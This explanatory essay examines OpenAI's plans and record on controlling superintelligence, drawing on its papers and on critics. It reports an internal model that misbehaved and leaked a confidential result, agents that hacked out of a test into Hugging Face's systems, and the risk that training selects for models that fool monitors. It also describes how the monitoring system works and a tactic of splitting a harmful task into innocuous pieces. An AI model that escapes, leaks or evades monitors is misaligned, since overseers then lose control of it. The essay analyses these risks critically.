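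The researcher agreed that OpenAI shouldn't build superintelligence at all if there was no safe way to do it, but thought the best way to find out was to take a particular path and study whether it looked safe so far. Researchers could measure problems along the way and try to fix them. If the fixes didn't seem to work, they could collect the evidence and make the most compelling case they could. The researcher admitted that this was riskier than settling the question in advance, but thought it was more tractable.

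This partly meets Mowshowitz's demand, because it treats failed fixes as evidence for stopping. But it leaves open how many failures would be enough, and the researchers would have to make their case to whoever decides. It also works only if an unsafe path looks unsafe early enough to stop.

The researcher was talking about using models inside OpenAI, and the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, added closer monitoring and then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything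 they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

That seems fair. People had time to notice the failures and stop the model, and they learned something that made it safer. But pausing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. This one had also published a research result that it was supposed to share only inside the company. The leak was harmless, but outsiders used the result in their own work even though OpenAI took it down quickly.

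This kind of learning depends on seeing what models do. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is less and less able to rely on its main monitoring method.

Altman's other reason for gradual release is to give society time to adapt, but the public can't adapt to a model that is only used internally. Pachocki expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development over the next few years, and much of that work will happen inside the companies. Some of the biggest steps towards superintelligence could then come before any release, when only the developers can learn from them.

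## Is there a plan for controlling superintelligence?

Altman's critics want him to present a plan for keeping control of a system far more capable than people are. They also want a plan for keeping the world stable once everyone commands such a system, which he hopes will happen by 2035. OpenAI could solve the first problem without solving the second, because people can use perfectly obedient AI against each other.

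The three essays contain neither. OpenAI has since written a lot about control, and by autumn 2026 it had working safeguards for its current models but no method for controlling superintelligence. It more or less said so in September, when it acknowledged that it did not yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (reported in Fortune, 2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, which many researchers expect to lead to superintelligence.

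### If everyone had a superintelligence

The LessWrong thread on "Three Observations" is mostly about the second plan. The contributor who posted the essay thought Altman was aiming in a reasonable direction, if you simply assume alignment succeeds. In the future he describes, nobody would rule permanently, and a superintelligence would help each person as much or as little as they like.

Another commenter granted the same assumption for the sake of argument and still expected disaster, because attack would be far easier than defence. Human bodies are fragile, and a superassistant could design viruses or microscopic machines to destroy them, or messages that hijack people's minds. Teaching the assistant to refuse wouldn't help for long, because a user could have it build another assistant that wouldn't refuse, or give it the job in harmless-looking pieces. The commenter could think of ways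 to make such a world stable, but they all looked "incredibly authoritarian", which Altman says he wants to avoid.

The argument is strong largely because so many people are involved. Suppose eight billion people have superassistants, and one in a billion carries out a catastrophic attack each year. That makes eight catastrophes a year. If attackers act independently, the rate would have to be below about one in a trillion per year for a better than even chance of a century without a catastrophe. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why refusals that work almost every time might not be enough.

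Attack's advantage over defence varies by field. In computer security, defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find and fix flaws first. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calls the present a "Defender's Window", in which labs can give defenders the strongest models before attackers have anything comparable. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. But OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the defenders' advantage "potentially temporary".

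Biology looks worse for defenders, since nobody can patch eight billion bodies. But a biological attacker needs physical materials, which governments can monitor. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed a California bill that would require companies selling synthetic genes to follow federal screening standards. Few people would call that authoritarian, so the commenter's claim is too strong for the threats of 2026. Such checks might not hold against a superintelligence looking for a way around them.

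The defender's window also exists only while some people have stronger AI than others, but Altman promises "unlimited genius" to everyone. Another LessWrong commenter asked what would stop a much more powerful AI from taking your resources, perhaps legally, even if you had your own cheap and friendly AI. The plan might work if the public always had the strongest AI, but as the commenter pointed out, the public doesn't have it even now.

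Several people in the thread tried to repair the plan:

- One suggested a single superintelligence that keeps everyone safe, with a personal assistant for each human. The same commenter then noticed that people who used their assistants sparingly would be hopelessly outcompeted, and proposed zones of the planet with different permitted levels of AI.
- Another thought the only sane version was one aligned superintelligence, or a coalition of them, to which everyone has equal access and which refuses to design bioweapons. Someone replied that it seemed bad to assume there must be a sane version.
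- A third would enforce a rule against aggression and then give everyone a giant pile of resources to use as they liked.

Each of these needs something powerful enough to overrule any user. Altman would then have to say who builds it and who sets its rules, which he doesn't do in the essays.

The commenter who feared attacks saw only three coherent readings of Altman: he wrote whatever would raise the stock price, he hadn't really thought about it, or he means to keep the superassistants for himself and wants public support in the meantime. Some others in the thread favoured the third. One argued that a man who planned authoritarian rule would never announce it. That is true, but Altman's silence isn't evidence of such a plan, because he would also be silent without one. Another commenter doubted that OpenAI had any concrete plan, because details would be controversial and the company probably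 hadn't felt much pressure to think them through. This explanation requires no hidden motive, and OpenAI's later statements are vague in the same places.

### Who would be in charge?

In his reply to "Three Observations," Mowshowitz doubted that people with "unlimited genius" would still make their own decisions. He also asked what would happen when they directed their geniuses to fight each other, and how many people Altman's "anyone" would include by 2035.

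A story Brockman told Stratechery illustrates the doubt about decisions. OpenAI was using its own model to help design a chip, and a month before a deadline the model had found some improvements. The engineers could have spent that month working out what it had done, but they let it look for more improvements and read the changes afterwards.

This turned out well, and the engineers had good reason to expect it would, because OpenAI had set up the design so that they could verify each change without understanding it. Most important decisions can't be checked this way. A government can't run a test overnight to confirm that a treaty or a tax reform is correct, and governments have deadlines too. Brockman said in the same interview that people must understand the systems they create and feel accountable for them, but his own team had put off that understanding under time pressure.

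### Why one company can't choose alone

At an AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI described whether AI complements workers or replaces them as a "design choice". Mowshowitz replied that this wasn't a plan, and that OpenAI couldn't carry it out even if it wanted to. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A developer that controls its AI can build it to assist people and not to replace them.
2. Once AI can do a whole job by itself, keeping a person involved adds cost and delay.
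3. Customers therefore prefer the version that works alone, and a rival will sell it to them.
4. A company or country that holds back loses ground, and the replacement happens anyway.
5. The choice works only if everyone makes it together, which takes international coordination.

He would welcome such coordination, but said that OpenAI would then "have to actually call for that".

The second step is the most doubtful, because a person may still improve the result. In his June response to "The Gentle Singularity", Mowshowitz used chess to show how that advantage can disappear. Humans working with AI beat AI alone for a short time, and then the humans no longer added anything. But chess is an unusually simple case because it has a clear winner and no customers. In other work, people or the law may require a human, and a country can protect its own doctors or judges without other countries'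 agreement. So the argument is strongest for work that crosses borders easily, such as software, and for competition between AI developers.

OpenAI has supplied some of the best evidence that competition makes it harder for AI labs to be cautious. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He added that he wasn't saying that greatly accelerating AI research was the right collective choice. If each lab reasons like this, they could all go faster than any of them thinks wise.

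Mowshowitz makes the same argument about control in general. He thinks that developers could in theory keep very capable AI as a mere tool, but that competition makes this almost impossible "short of actions no one involved is going to like".

By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for coordination. Lehane wrote that the company was increasingly convinced compatible international standards would be necessary, including standards for when to slow or stop development. With that, OpenAI concedes much of the argument about safety. But the statement doesn't cover workers, and OpenAI's design choice there would face the same pressure.

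### What OpenAI has offered on control

OpenAI made its most direct attempt at the first plan before the essays appeared. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align stronger systems. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both leaders left, and Leike said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety.

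The closest thing to a binding commitment is the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to deploy models that reach a threshold until it has built safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, but it decides for itself when a model has reached a threshold and when the safeguards are good enough. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what to do at the Critical level.

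In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level, for cybersecurity, and set stronger safeguards for its release. The trigger has therefore changed what OpenAI does, but it only determines when to add protection or wait. It doesn't provide a way to control a superintelligence, and by August OpenAI was already preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

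"The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) has something that looks more like a plan. Altman proposes solving alignment first, then spreading superintelligence widely and keeping it from being too concentrated in anyone's hands. He describes an aligned system as one that reliably acts "towards what we collectively really want over the long-term". He gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they exploit people's short-term preferences against their long-term ones. Society would set broad bounds, and users would have a lot of freedom within them.

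Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing the essay but objected that the plan doesn't say how to solve alignment. He also thought it might contradict itself, because if every AI acts on what humanity collectively wants, it isn't clear how much freedom any one user has. He asked who would decide the bounds, and how spreading power beyond any one country fits with the talk that America must win the race. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, worried that the social media example gives the wrong impression, since he mainly fears that nobody will be able to align superintelligence with any goal at all. Jeffrey Ladish, another safety researcher, thought Altman had the right goal but was wildly optimistic about achieving it.

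Mowshowitz did excuse Altman's vagueness about society, because Altman has little to gain from naming painful political trade-offs years early, and people can settle many of them after superintelligence arrives if they are still alive and in control. That reasoning doesn't excuse the vagueness about alignment, which has to come first. Altman's essay offers two goals in the right order.

In November 2025, OpenAI went further in *AI progress and recommendations*. It said that nobody should deploy a superintelligence until they can "robustly align and control" it, which critics had wanted to hear from Altman. It added that this "requires more technical work", and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement. The principle is clear, but OpenAI doesn't say what would count as robust control or who would judge it.

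OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page proposal published in April, is a set of ideas for discussion, mainly on social questions such as taxes and working hours. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, saw a company presenting itself as the responsible steward of superintelligence while under pressure from rivals and a coming stock market listing. In June OpenAI then proposed a federal framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes the company's warning in that proposal that recursive self-improvement will increase competition between developers and between nations, and create problems that existing institutions can't handle.

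The most concrete measures came after the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and built a new monitoring system. Mowshowitz reprinted the details of the system, in which detectors monitor the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI models for investigation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity requires.

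OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, describes testing this method through trials on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to get past the monitors. The company's overall account of its safeguards, published on 18 November, adds a way to stop models quickly. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Noticing a problem and deciding to act on it will usually take much longer.

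Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for the pause, which he called a substantial step, but he doesn't think monitoring can solve the central problem. In his view, alignment has to work, and monitoring and security are there to limit the damage when it doesn't. If developers treat all three as equally important, they may get better at catching misaligned models without making fewer of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised the worse possibility that OpenAI may be selecting for models that fool its monitors if it removes the attempts they catch and keeps training with the rest. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company was trying to be careful about this, and the October document has a section on it.

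OpenAI's leaders don't present monitoring as the whole answer. Pachocki wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment while keeping people involved, a plan close to what the Superalignment team proposed in 2023. He concedes that progress on alignment may not stay far enough ahead of progress in intelligence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star".

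Brockman was the most confident. He told Stratechery that human control is a "core invariant" to maintain forever. The interviewer asked whether giving AI fewer rules and letting it figure things out must ultimately make it uncontrollable. Brockman answered that safety, security and alignment were almost becoming the bottleneck to development, that OpenAI would raise its standards for all three, and that the company could see a way to make models easier to monitor. He gave a goal and some reasons for hope, but didn't explain how people would keep control of AI far more capable than those checking it.

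### Why critics ask about trust

OpenAI's character matters more because the company has no plan that outsiders can check, and everyone else depends on it to notice that it is in danger and stop.

Mowshowitz wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI had lost almost all its high-level safety researchers, up to the level of co-founder. In "Reflections", Altman attributes turnover to growth, saying that teams change as companies scale and interests diverge. Mowshowitz accepted that some turnover was inevitable but thought this explanation missed why people were worried. He said many of those who left had joined because OpenAI promised to build AGI safely and for everyone's benefit, whereas Altman now remembered the pitch as "just come build AGI". The departures are mixed evidence about OpenAI's commitment to safety, though. John Schulman, a co-founder who left in August 2024 to work on alignment at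 Anthropic, a rival lab, said that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to such research.

A similar dispute broke out in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied it and said the leaders of this work all report to its head of safety. Both sides agree that separate senior staff are responsible for biological and cyber risks, so they disagree mostly about whether those staff still form a team.

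Critics also point to OpenAI's track record. A LessWrong post from July 2026, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, counts at least three high-profile failures in how the company trained its models to behave, starting with GPT-4o's flattery. Failures like these weaken the case for relying on OpenAI's judgement with stronger systems, though they don't show bad faith.

Altman wrote in "Reflections" that OpenAI cannot be a normal company. Mowshowitz replied that Altman was trying to turn it into one, and asked why anyone should trust that structure in the situation Altman described. If the idea was to trust Altman personally, Mowshowitz asked why Altman thought he had earned it. The August 2026 pause is the best answer so far, because OpenAI gave something up by pausing. But Mowshowitz thought OpenAI paused mainly because its misaligned models and inadequate oversight left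 it little choice.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of "Reflections" had a different objection, that it is astonishingly arrogant for a company to think it can make this decision on behalf of literally everyone. A better safety record wouldn't answer this objection, because even if Altman were entirely honest and OpenAI's methods worked, nobody outside the company would have agreed to the risk or had a say in how much of it to take.

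Lehane partly agrees. He wrote that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks, and that democratically accountable standards should replace those rules. Some of OpenAI's critics want the company to act on this view. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, said in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that he hoped the April proposal meant OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". In October OpenAI said it would soon publish concrete proposals for pacing the development of frontier AI.
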